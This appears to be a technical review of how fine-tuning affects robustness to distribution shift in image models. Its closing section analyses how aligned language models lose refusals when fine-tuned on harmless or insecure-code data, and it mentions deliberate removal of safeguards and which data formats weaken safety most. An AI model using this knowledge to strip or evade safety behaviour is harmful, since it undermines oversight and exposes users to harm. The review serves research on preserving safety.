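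In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also be inversely related. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. Within most of the networks, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they jointly trained sets of 24 heads with a penalty that made the heads rely on different features. They also found inverse relations, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

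Earlier surveys could easily have missed these downward trends. When Teney and colleagues kept only the heads trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. Choosing every model by in-distribution accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards models that are more robust but somewhat less accurate in-distribution.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one set of conditions that reverses the line. The study fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet models on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among models that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy under shift. Without label noise, the relation was positive despite the regional shortcut. It was also positive,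 though weaker, when early stopping, regularisation or a smaller network prevented models from fitting all the noisy labels.

Models' in-distribution accuracy can correlate positively with their accuracy on a whole shifted test set but negatively with their accuracy on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect whether chest X-rays showed a medical finding. The models' in-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on 71,433 images from a hospital system not used in training. On a subset of 55,000 of those images, the correlation was −0.60.

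They found the subset by searching for images that made the correlation as low as possible, so it isn't a typical sample. But they searched with one group of models and tested the subset on another, and neither random subsets nor the images misclassified most often gave a negative correlation. The size of such subsets also varied widely. In PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6 percent of the shifted images.

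Effective robustness is misleading where the line slopes down. Suppose a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights lowers in-distribution accuracy by 1 point and raises accuracy under shift by 5 points, exactly as a downward line predicts. Its effective robustness is zero, even though it improves the model on the data that matter. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that a shift that exposes reliance on spurious features should not produce an upward-sloping line. By that standard, most of the popular benchmarks it examines are poor tests of whether a method avoids shortcuts.

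### Test data that pretraining may have covered

Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness for models trained on ImageNet, which contains few sketches or paintings. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has already seen such pictures during training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization (2023)* raises a related problem in domain generalization research, where a model must work on a kind of data absent from its training set. The standard definition requires unseen test data but does not mention pretrained weights, which may already carry information about that data.

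This overlap takes two forms. Pretraining may have included some of the test images, in which case the score partly reflects memorization. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, but note that Radford and colleagues considered direct overlap unlikely for CLIP. Pretraining may also have included other images of the same kind, such as many sketches of dogs. The resulting familiarity is a legitimate benefit that robust fine-tuning tries to preserve, but it means that a high score isn't evidence that the model can handle new kinds of images.

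Methods that start from the same pretrained model share the same overlap between pretraining and test images, so comparing them is safer than comparing different pretrained models. The overlap may still affect some methods more than others. If the pretrained model has memorised some test images, a method that keeps it close to its original weights will probably preserve more of what it memorised. Removing near-duplicates of the pretraining images from the test set would address this, but it requires access to the pretraining data, which companies often keep private.

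### What a fair comparison should report

Most of these problems are less serious if a study plots out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy instead of reporting a single score. Each method has a setting that trades one accuracy for the other, such as α, the strength of a penalty, the learning rate or the number of epochs. Varying this setting traces a curve, and one method is better than another wherever its curve is higher at the same in-distribution accuracy. This comparison needs no baseline from other models, and it works even where the trend across those models slopes down. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much in-distribution accuracy the user is willing to give up.

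A user still has to pick one point on the curve, usually without labelled data from the shifted distribution. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. It compares nine training methods on seven datasets and finds that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matches the best published results. A study should therefore mark the point that its rule selects without any shifted data. If it also shows the best point on the shifted test set, it should label that point as an upper limit.

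The rule matters because in-distribution accuracy can be almost useless for choosing between settings, as it was for the two learning rates Wortsman and colleagues compared. Teney and colleagues' warning about selection also applies here. A study that keeps only the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy cannot reveal a trade-off, so the curve should include the rejected settings and intermediate checkpoints.

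Researchers should report a score for each shifted test set alongside any average, because the average would hide opposite results such as CLIP's on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. For the same reason, they should report separate scores for known subgroups within a test set, such as regions, hospitals or diagnoses.

Each result should also include several runs with different random seeds and show their spread. On Camelyon17, much of the variation in accuracy under distribution shift remained even after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model. Many published gaps between methods for preserving CLIP's robustness are only one or two percentage points, so a single run of each can easily rank the methods incorrectly.

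## When staying close to the pretrained model hurts

Researchers have tested preservation methods mostly on CLIP and ImageNet, where the pretrained model already recognises the classes. Full fine-tuning did better than a linear probe when the features came from the weaker MoCo-v1, and it beat LP-FT on CIFAR-10. In such cases, the pretrained features may lack something the task needs or carry a bias, or the method may freeze the wrong layers.

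### Features that pretraining did not supply

In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset whose OOD images come from a new hospital. The table gives accuracy in percent after mixing the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. The full training set has about 302,000 images, and the last two columns average over training sets of 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 images.

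| α | ID, full set | OOD, full set | ID, small sets | OOD, small sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 50.5 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 0.5 | 75.7 | 70.6 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 99.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 87.7 |

The zero-shot model performs at chance on this two-class task. Averaging its weights equally with those of the fine-tuned model lowered OOD accuracy by 24 points with the full training set and by 28 points with the small ones. Interpolation also failed the connectivity condition that CLIP met on ImageNet. With the small sets, sending a random half of the images to each model would give 69.6 percent OOD accuracy, almost 10 points more than averaging the weights.

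Singh and colleagues nevertheless report that WiSE-FT was the only method to improve CLIP's robustness on Camelyon17 at every training-set size. From α values of 0, 0.5 and 1, they chose the one with the highest ID accuracy. This was 1, so the model they call WiSE-FT is the plain fine-tuned model.

Much of the zero-shot failure comes from the classifier built from class names. A new classifier trained on CLIP's frozen features with the small datasets reached 77.3 percent OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning added 10 points, most of which probably came from changing the features. CLIP's huge pretraining set was no advantage here. A classifier on frozen features from DINO, which was trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, reached 84.3 percent.

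Plain fine-tuning from the class-name head also beat LP-FT by 7 to 17 points OOD, depending on the size of the training set. The size of this gap is uncertain because each figure averages only two runs. LP-FT's ID accuracy also fell from 87.6 to 76.1 percent as the training set grew from 3,000 to 30,000 images, which suggests that the tuning was unstable.

Interpolation can still work when the zero-shot score is low. On wildlife camera photographs, zero-shot CLIP scored 16.8 percent OOD, which is poor but far above the 0.5 percent expected from guessing among 182 species. After training on the full set, interpolation with α = 0.5 scored 44.9 percent OOD, compared with 33.9 percent for LP-FT.

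Other medical results agree that frozen features can be inadequate. In the experiments of *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), linear probing had the lowest validation AUC of all the strategies compared, at 59.5 percent. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50.)

But training every layer does not guarantee better performance. *FoMoH* (2025) compared models pretrained on health records with traditional supervised models on tasks where at least one linear probe had trailed the supervised models. Fine-tuning did not consistently close the gap, even with 100,000 training samples, and it made predictions of some rare conditions worse. Either pretraining had missed these conditions or fine-tuning overfitted to the few positive cases.

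### Biases inherited from pretraining

According to the distortion theory, fine-tuning leaves features unchanged in directions that the training data do not cover, so it preserves bad features as well as good ones. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) make this argument for a linear classifier in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* Suppose the classifier's pretrained weights are (1, 3), and the second input measures how much of a yellow square appears in the corner of an image. If no image in the new task contains a square, the second input is always zero and its weight stays at 3, however long training continues. A square in a test image then adds 3 to the score.

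To test this in deep networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset, and adapted it to other datasets without squares. They then pasted the square onto test images that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it then misclassified. Networks pretrained with the square made more of these errors than networks pretrained on clean images. The effect was weaker after full fine-tuning than after linear probing. With other architectures, the effect persisted under linear probing, but full fine-tuning seemed to make the networks more resistant.

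Putting squares in the new training data at random, so that they predict nothing, removed the bias under full fine-tuning but only reduced it under linear probing. This is probably because some features respond both to the square and to something useful, and a probe can only reweight features, so it cannot separate the two.

Such biases also occur without anyone planting them. Networks trained on ImageNet, which has a class for chain-link fences, associate chain-like patterns with that class. CIFAR-10 has no fence class, but overlaying a chain-like pattern on its test images still skewed the predictions of ImageNet-pretrained networks towards one class, after both linear probing and full fine-tuning. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 showed no such skew.

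In another experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained a network on celebrity portraits in which most of the old faces were male and most of the young ones female. After they adapted it to portraits of equal numbers of old and young women, it still tended to classify men as old. With linear probing, this tendency remained even when they added equal numbers of old and young men to the new training data.

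Sensitivity to adversarial changes also transfers. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18s to classify pet photographs. Under small adversarial changes, accuracy was 40.2 percent for a network trained from scratch, 15.7 percent for an ImageNet-pretrained network after full fine-tuning, and 3.4 percent after linear probing. On unaltered photographs, both pretrained networks were far more accurate than the one trained from scratch. A perturbation computed from the pretrained network also caused errors in the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected those trained from scratch, so the weakness very likely came from pretraining.

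Models pretrained on tissue images can represent the medical centre an image came from more strongly than the disease it shows. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) grouped the features of one such model, Phikon-v2, into clusters and compared these with the true categories, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Before fine-tuning, the clusters scored 0.46 for matching the medical centre and 0.00 for matching the presence of cancer. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.67 for matching the biological class. Every model in the study ranked higher overall across robustness and performance benchmarks after fine-tuning.

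Updating the features helped most where the shortcut was most misleading. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) compared the pathology model UNI with and without LoRA fine-tuning on three OOD tests. On the test with the most severe spurious correlation, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 44.6 to 65.5 percent for lung tissue and from 72.2 to 84.5 percent for kidney tissue. On the two milder tests, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 6.0 points.

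### Biases in the fine-tuning data

A well-chosen pretrained model cannot be relied on to correct a bias in the new training data. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) distinguish this problem from a failure to extrapolate, which is poor performance on kinds of input missing from the training data. They prove that in logistic regression, as in the earlier linear model of CLIP, the pretrained weights affect the result only outside the span of the training data. If cats in the training photographs are usually indoors and dogs usually outdoors, indoor dogs are rare but not new, and the final model will rely on the background equally whatever its pretrained weights.

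Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by altering ImageNet. In one version, half of the training images had a colour tint that revealed their class, while the test images had random tints. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to this change, measured against a vision transformer trained from scratch. They had substantial effective robustness when the test images were upside down or had tints absent from training.

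Natural shifts gave a similar result. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a near-replica of ImageNet, was 1.8 points. For ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the shifted images from ImageNet images. The pretrained models' advantage was much larger on the images that looked unlike ImageNet.

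The two problems can overlap. When the tint indicated the class in 90 percent of training images, the pretrained models did show some effective robustness, perhaps because the exceptions were so rare that handling them resembled extrapolation. This may also explain why pretraining helped in the earlier domino experiment when 5 percent of the training digits did not match.

Keeping a fine-tuned model very close to the pretrained one can prevent it from learning the shortcut. CLIP models that started from the class-name head and barely changed kept their effective robustness to the tint, but they generally had lower accuracy on both the original and shifted images because they had not learned much of the task.

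Changing the data worked better. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, 24 percent of the women are blond but only 2 percent of the men, so a classifier of hair colour can use gender as a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 portraits of women and edited a copy of each to have the opposite hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA, measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs were also robust but much less accurate, even with many more examples. Pretraining evidently allowed CLIP to apply what it learned from women to men, while the edited pairs removed the shortcut. This approach requires knowing what the shortcut is.

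### Preserving the wrong layers

Most preservation methods assume that the early layers are general and the last ones are task-specific. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best layers to train depend on the type of shift. Unlike in most of the experiments so far, they fine-tuned on a small *labelled* sample from the shifted distribution and chose settings using held-out data from it.

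In the two-input network, training only the feature weights can work better than training the head or the whole network. Suppose the head is v = 1 and the feature weights are (1, 0), which gave correct answers for earlier inputs because they all lay on the first axis. The correct answer is now x₁ + x₂, and the only new training example is (0, 1), where the answer is 1. The feature is zero for this example, so training the head alone changes nothing, and LP-FT therefore gives the same result as full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning fits the example with a head of 1.272 and a second feature weight of 0.786, but the larger head raises the output at (1, 0) from the correct value of 1 to 1.272. Training only the feature weights leaves the head at 1, raises the second feature weight to 1, and gives the right answer for every input.

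Lee and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for two-layer linear networks fine-tuned on few new examples. They also show that changing only the first layer can undo any invertible linear change to the inputs, while changing only the head may not. If the labels are rescaled instead, changing only the head is always enough, but changing only the first layer may not be.

In the main experiments, a network was first trained on the original distribution, and then one part of it was fine-tuned on the shifted distribution. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent for CLIP's ViT-B/16.

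| Part trained on the shifted data | Camelyon17 | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding layer (first) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that a new hospital changes the lighting of the images, which the first layer can correct, while a new region changes the shape and spacing of buildings, which later blocks represent. These explanations are plausible, but they cover only two datasets, and some of the scores on the satellite dataset varied by several points between runs.

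A more controlled experiment added random noise to one block of a trained ResNet-26 and then retrained different parts. When the noise was in the first block, retraining only that block gave 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 87.8 percent for retraining everything and 33.7 percent for retraining only the last layer. When the noise was in a later part, retraining only that part was less than a point better than retraining everything. The evidence for training fewer layers is therefore strongest when the damage is near the input.

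Lee and colleagues' finding that adapting the first layer helps seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' study of optimizers, in which freezing the embedding layer helped SGD. The training data may explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues trained on the original distribution, so adapting the first layer to it could make the network less suitable for another. Lee and colleagues trained on the distribution they tested on, where the same kind of adaptation helps. Their results give little evidence about which layers to train when no shifted examples are available.

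For users who don't know what kind of shift they face, Lee and colleagues set each layer's learning rate according to the ratio of its gradient norm to its weight norm. This method matched or beat full fine-tuning on seven tasks with a single training run. Fine-tuning each block separately and choosing the best one on held-out shifted data worked better on most of the tasks.

### Keeping the features and replacing the head

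A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the reliable features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appeared on its usual background. The network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4 percent. On images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, its accuracy on the worse class was 94.0 percent, almost the same as for a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its head gave too much weight to the background.

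Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), reverses the order of LP-FT. It first trains the whole network on the biased data, then discards the head and trains a new one on a small held-out set in which all groups, such as water birds on land, are equally common. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and shortcut | Worst group, original head | Worst group, DFR | Average, original head | Average, DFR |
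|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA hair colour, gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Sentence pairs, negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments, mentions of social groups | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Average accuracy falls because the averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works.

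Pretraining and DFR can also complement each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that, on satellite images from later years, each improved effective robustness in the worst region, and combining them improved it most. The two methods corrected errors on mostly different images. Here too, DFR trained the new head on labelled data from outside the original training distribution.

A new head cannot recover features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on two-part images called dominoes, in which a simple digit in one half always revealed the label. A new head could then use the other half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a CIFAR-10 photograph. Retraining the head of an ImageNet network on images without their natural textures raised its reliance on shape from 21 to 34 percent, while training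 the whole network on such images gave 81 percent.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions and found a further drawback. In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images for the balanced and test sets.

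| Group | Accuracy, original head | Accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |

DFR found many more cancers but raised the false alarm rate on benign lesions without a patch from 6 to 22 percent. Part of this change may come from class balance rather than patches. Malignant images make up 12 percent of the training set but half of the balanced set, which would make any new head more likely to predict cancer.

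Le and colleagues also used heat maps to examine individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion or only to the patch, but others responded to the lesion until a patch appeared and then switched to the patch. DFR kept some of these mixed features. Le and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps are imprecise, but mixed features would also explain why linear probing could not fully remove the yellow-square bias.

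Several later methods retrain the head to improve robustness without using group labels. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) concludes that two of them, class-balanced retraining and automatic feature reweighting, work mainly because they make the groups more balanced in the held-out data used to train the new head.

### Checks before choosing how much to preserve

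Linear-probe accuracy is the check that takes the least compute. If a probe does much worse than full fine-tuning on held-out in-distribution data, the features probably need to change. A high probe score is less informative, since it may come from a shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds. It also helps to compare against a model trained from scratch or a conventional statistical model, because the health-record results show that a pretrained model can do worse than such a model even after fine-tuning.

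It is therefore worth leaving a whole hospital, region or camera out of training and comparing the probe with full fine-tuning on that group, preferably repeating this for several groups. If the probe does better, that favours LP-FT, a penalty or interpolation. If full fine-tuning does better, the pretrained features probably lack something or carry a bias, and preserving them strongly would keep the fault. If both do badly on a known group, retraining the head on balanced data helps locate the problem, since a large recovery means the features were adequate. Each comparison needs several runs.

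Once a fine-tuned model exists, plotting the interpolation curve takes little extra compute. On ImageNet, CLIP's in-distribution accuracy peaked before α reached 1 (the fully fine-tuned model), so mixing in some of the pretrained weights helped even in distribution. On Camelyon17, accuracy kept rising until α = 1, which is a reason not to mix in the pretrained weights. If accuracy at intermediate values of α falls below the straight line between the endpoints, the two sets of weights do not average well. For a network without a class-name head, Singh and colleagues interpolated between the linear probe and the LP-FT model instead.

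These comparisons won't reveal a bias that the pretrained and fine-tuned models share, unless the held-out groups happen to expose it. Salman and colleagues test for such a bias more directly by pasting the suspected feature onto validation images and counting how many predictions change.

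## Loss of safety behaviour when aligned language models are fine-tuned

Language models can also lose earlier abilities during fine-tuning. After pretraining a model on text, developers usually train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and researchers call the result an aligned model. If a customer then fine-tunes it for their own task, the model often refuses fewer harmful requests, even when the customer's data are harmless. Harmful requests correspond to the OOD images in the earlier experiments because neither appears in the fine-tuning data.

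### Refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on popular instruction datasets. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general requests with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. For Llama-2 they used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage of answers with the worst rating.

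| Model and fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own standing instructions to the model. People can also deliberately fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as cheap and hard to prevent.

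Safety behaviour was consistently more vulnerable to fine-tuning in the malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning categories than in the others. An average can hide such differences, and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues that fine-tuning methods should limit how often safety gets worse rather than the average safety loss.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They removed safety-related questions from Alpaca and Dolly and trained with five random seeds. Harmful answers became more frequent for both models on both datasets, but the size of the increase varied. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of harmful requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. If a defence improves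 safety by a few points in a single run, the improvement may therefore be due to the seed.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) ran the most varied replication, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They fine-tuned four aligned models for one epoch with LoRA on harmless data from up to five fields. The table gives the average refusal rate (in percent) over seven sets of harmful requests and its change after fine-tuning (in percentage points).

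| Model | Before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | | |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Each figure comes from a single run, but drops of 20 percentage points or more are much larger than the variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found. Refusal rates sometimes differed sharply across the seven test sets. After training on medical data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5 percent of the requests in one set and 22.1 percent in another.

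Performance on the new task does not show whether a model has lost safety behaviour. In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions stayed the same, but its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell by 29.5 percentage points.

All of these models are small or old, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is uncertain.

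### Where the analogy with image models is weak

According to the distortion account, safety behaviour would be lost because fine-tuning changes the features of harmless requests but leaves those of harmful requests mostly unchanged. The later layers would adapt to the changed features and then process the unchanged ones incorrectly, so the model would no longer identify which requests to refuse.

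The first difficulty is that a language model usually keeps its trained output layer. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) both before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't need the new random head that causes the error in the distortion theorem. CLIP had no random head either when it started from a head built from class names, but it still lost accuracy under distribution shift. The absence of a random head therefore doesn't rule out distortion from other causes.

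In the linear theory, features stay fixed only for inputs orthogonal to everything in the training set. Harmful requests do not meet this condition. A request for malware shares most of its words and grammar with a request for an ordinary program, so training on ordinary programming requests should also change how the model represents requests for malware.

The third difficulty is that the theory assumes one function is correct for both kinds of input, and that fine-tuning learns it on the training data but fails to carry it over. But a dataset in which every request receives a helpful answer is also consistent with the rule "always answer". A model that learns this rule has generalised from its data, but in a way its developers did not want.

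A small model shows how refusals can disappear without any distortion. Suppose that whether a language model refuses depends on the score

r = b + c·h

where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−r)). With b = −2 and c = 5, the model refuses 12 percent of harmless requests and 95 percent of harmful ones. Now train b and c on harmless requests that all receive answers. Lowering b reduces the loss, but c gets no gradient because h is always 0. By the time b reaches −6, the model refuses almost no harmless requests, but it also refuses only 27 percent of harmful ones.

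The feature h has not changed and still separates the two kinds of request perfectly. The loss of safety comes entirely from b, which affects both kinds of request. This resembles a bias in the fine-tuning data more than distortion. It is also a simple case of a tension between being helpful and being harmless, which is one of two explanations that Qi and colleagues suggest. The other is catastrophic forgetting.

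The small model also predicts a result from Fraser and colleagues, who had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This left it far less harmful than fine-tuning on the original answers did. With Dolly, safety improved after one epoch but ended slightly below its starting level. In the small model, the model's own answers would include refusals for 12 percent of harmless requests. Since b = −2 already gives this rate, training on them would not change b.

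Ren and colleagues' energy account also predicts this. When a model trains on samples from its own probabilities, its errors average to zero at the start, so the average gradient is also zero. The result therefore shows that the damage depends on the content of the answers and not only on the mechanics of fine-tuning. It does not show whether the cause is a shared shift towards answering or some other effect of larger updates.

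### The first few words of an answer

A refusal is usually recognizable from its first few words. According to the idea of shallow safety alignment, safety training mainly changes the probabilities of these words and affects the rest of the answer much less. In the small model, r would then determine the probability that the first word begins a refusal. Real aligned models refuse few plainly harmless requests, so the data would change b less than in the example. But fine-tuning on answers that open in a different style would change the probabilities of the first words for every request.

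In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the aligned version of Qwen2.5-7B with the pretrained-only version on safe answers to harmful questions, and listed the 50 tokens whose probability alignment had raised most. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide". When they raised the scores of these 50 tokens in the pretrained version, its rate of harmful answers fell from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. When they raised the scores of random tokens instead, the rate was 35.0 percent.

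This is good evidence that a few common words are enough to produce refusals. It is weaker evidence that safety training works only through those words, because the test used only harmful questions, and a model pushed towards "I cannot" would probably refuse harmless ones too. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* offers some indirect support, as it found that three common safety training methods only minimally change the feed-forward layers' weights. This suggests that later training might not need to change much to undo them.

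If the shallow account is right, the features that represent harmful requests could remain intact even as the model stops refusing them. Fine-tuning would damage how the last layers turn those features into the first word of the response.

### Curvature of the training loss

Safety might instead depend on a small number of directions in the space of weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the loss of safety by

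½ Δᵀ F Δ

Here Δ is the total change in the weights and F is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each direction of change. They estimated F for parts of the network from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity.

A random update would barely move the weights along these directions. On average, a fraction d/n of its squared length lies in any d of the n directions. For 1,000 sensitive directions in a model with 7 billion weights, that is one part in seven million. Since fine-tuning on harmless data does reduce safety, something must steer the weights along the sensitive directions.

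The task gradient g may point partly into them from the start. The movement there then grows in proportion to training time t, and the safety loss grows with t². Springer and colleagues are more interested in the case where g initially avoids the sensitive directions. Under gradient flow, the weights move by

Δ(t) = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + smaller terms

where H contains the second derivatives of the task loss. The second term describes how the path bends, and it can enter directions that g itself avoids.

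Two weights are enough to show this. Let a be a weight that the task needs and s one that safety depends on, with both starting at 0, and let the task loss be

½(a − 1)² + c·a·s + ½s²

The gradient for s is c·a + s, which is 0 at the start, so the first step changes only a. As a grows roughly as t, the gradient for s becomes about c·t, and s moves to about −c·t²/2. If the safety loss is (λ/2)s², it grows as λc²t⁴/8, so while t is small, doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

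Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound with this fourth power for general smooth models. They call the resulting degradation structurally inevitable, but the bound implies it only if Hg has a substantial component in the sensitive directions. They did not measure this component because doing so requires too much computation for a language model. The fourth power also doesn't clearly explain the sudden collapses they cite. Early in training, it grows more slowly than a square, so a loss of safety behaviour within the first few steps could equally come from a gradient that overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start.

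The experiments tested the sensitivity formula more directly than the bending of the path. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the final weight changes. With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for the datasets that did the most harm, with one exception. With LoRA, there was no clear relation. Even with full fine-tuning, the score includes both kinds of movement and does not distinguish between them.

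Distortion in the two-input example is a first-order effect because the output at the unfamiliar input depends directly on the head, which has a nonzero gradient from the first step. The two accounts also differ in what goes wrong. Distortion does not change the features of unfamiliar inputs, while in the curvature account fine-tuning changes the weights that safe answers depend on.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports a third pattern, in which weights drift increasingly towards "danger directions" during harmless fine-tuning while the "safety directions" stay unchanged. This would fit a model that keeps what it learned about refusing but develops a competing tendency to comply.

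### Changes in internal representations

Fine-tuning on narrow data that are not harmless can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, examined a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that researchers had fine-tuned to write code with security flaws. Giordani compared its activations with those of the aligned model it came from and of the original pretrained model. In each layer l, the difference between the average activations of the last two models gives an alignment direction:

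alignment direction in layer l = average of aligned model − average of pretrained model

Along this direction, the fine-tuned model stayed close to the aligned model in the early layers and moved back towards the pretrained one in deeper layers. It also assigned a harmful sentence about the same probability as the pretrained model did, which was much higher than the aligned model's. Giordani concludes that fine-tuning erodes alignment and lets older behaviour return.

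Giordani also extracted the main directions in which alignment had changed the final layer's activations, separately for insecure code and for toxic answers. The strongest direction for toxic answers was very similar to the second strongest for insecure code. The damage may spread because both kinds of good behaviour depend on a shared direction, and training that weakens it for code could weaken it elsewhere.

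These results show that internal features can change a great deal, but they are a poor test of distortion. Giordani measured the drift on insecure code, the kind of data the model had trained on, where every account predicts change. A model can also shift towards its pretrained state along one line without returning to it in other respects.

### Similar data and training settings

Some researchers expect fine-tuning to weaken safety more when its data resemble the safety data. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses theoretically how this similarity affects the trade-off between safety and new abilities. The format of the data may also matter. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation tended to weaken safety the most.

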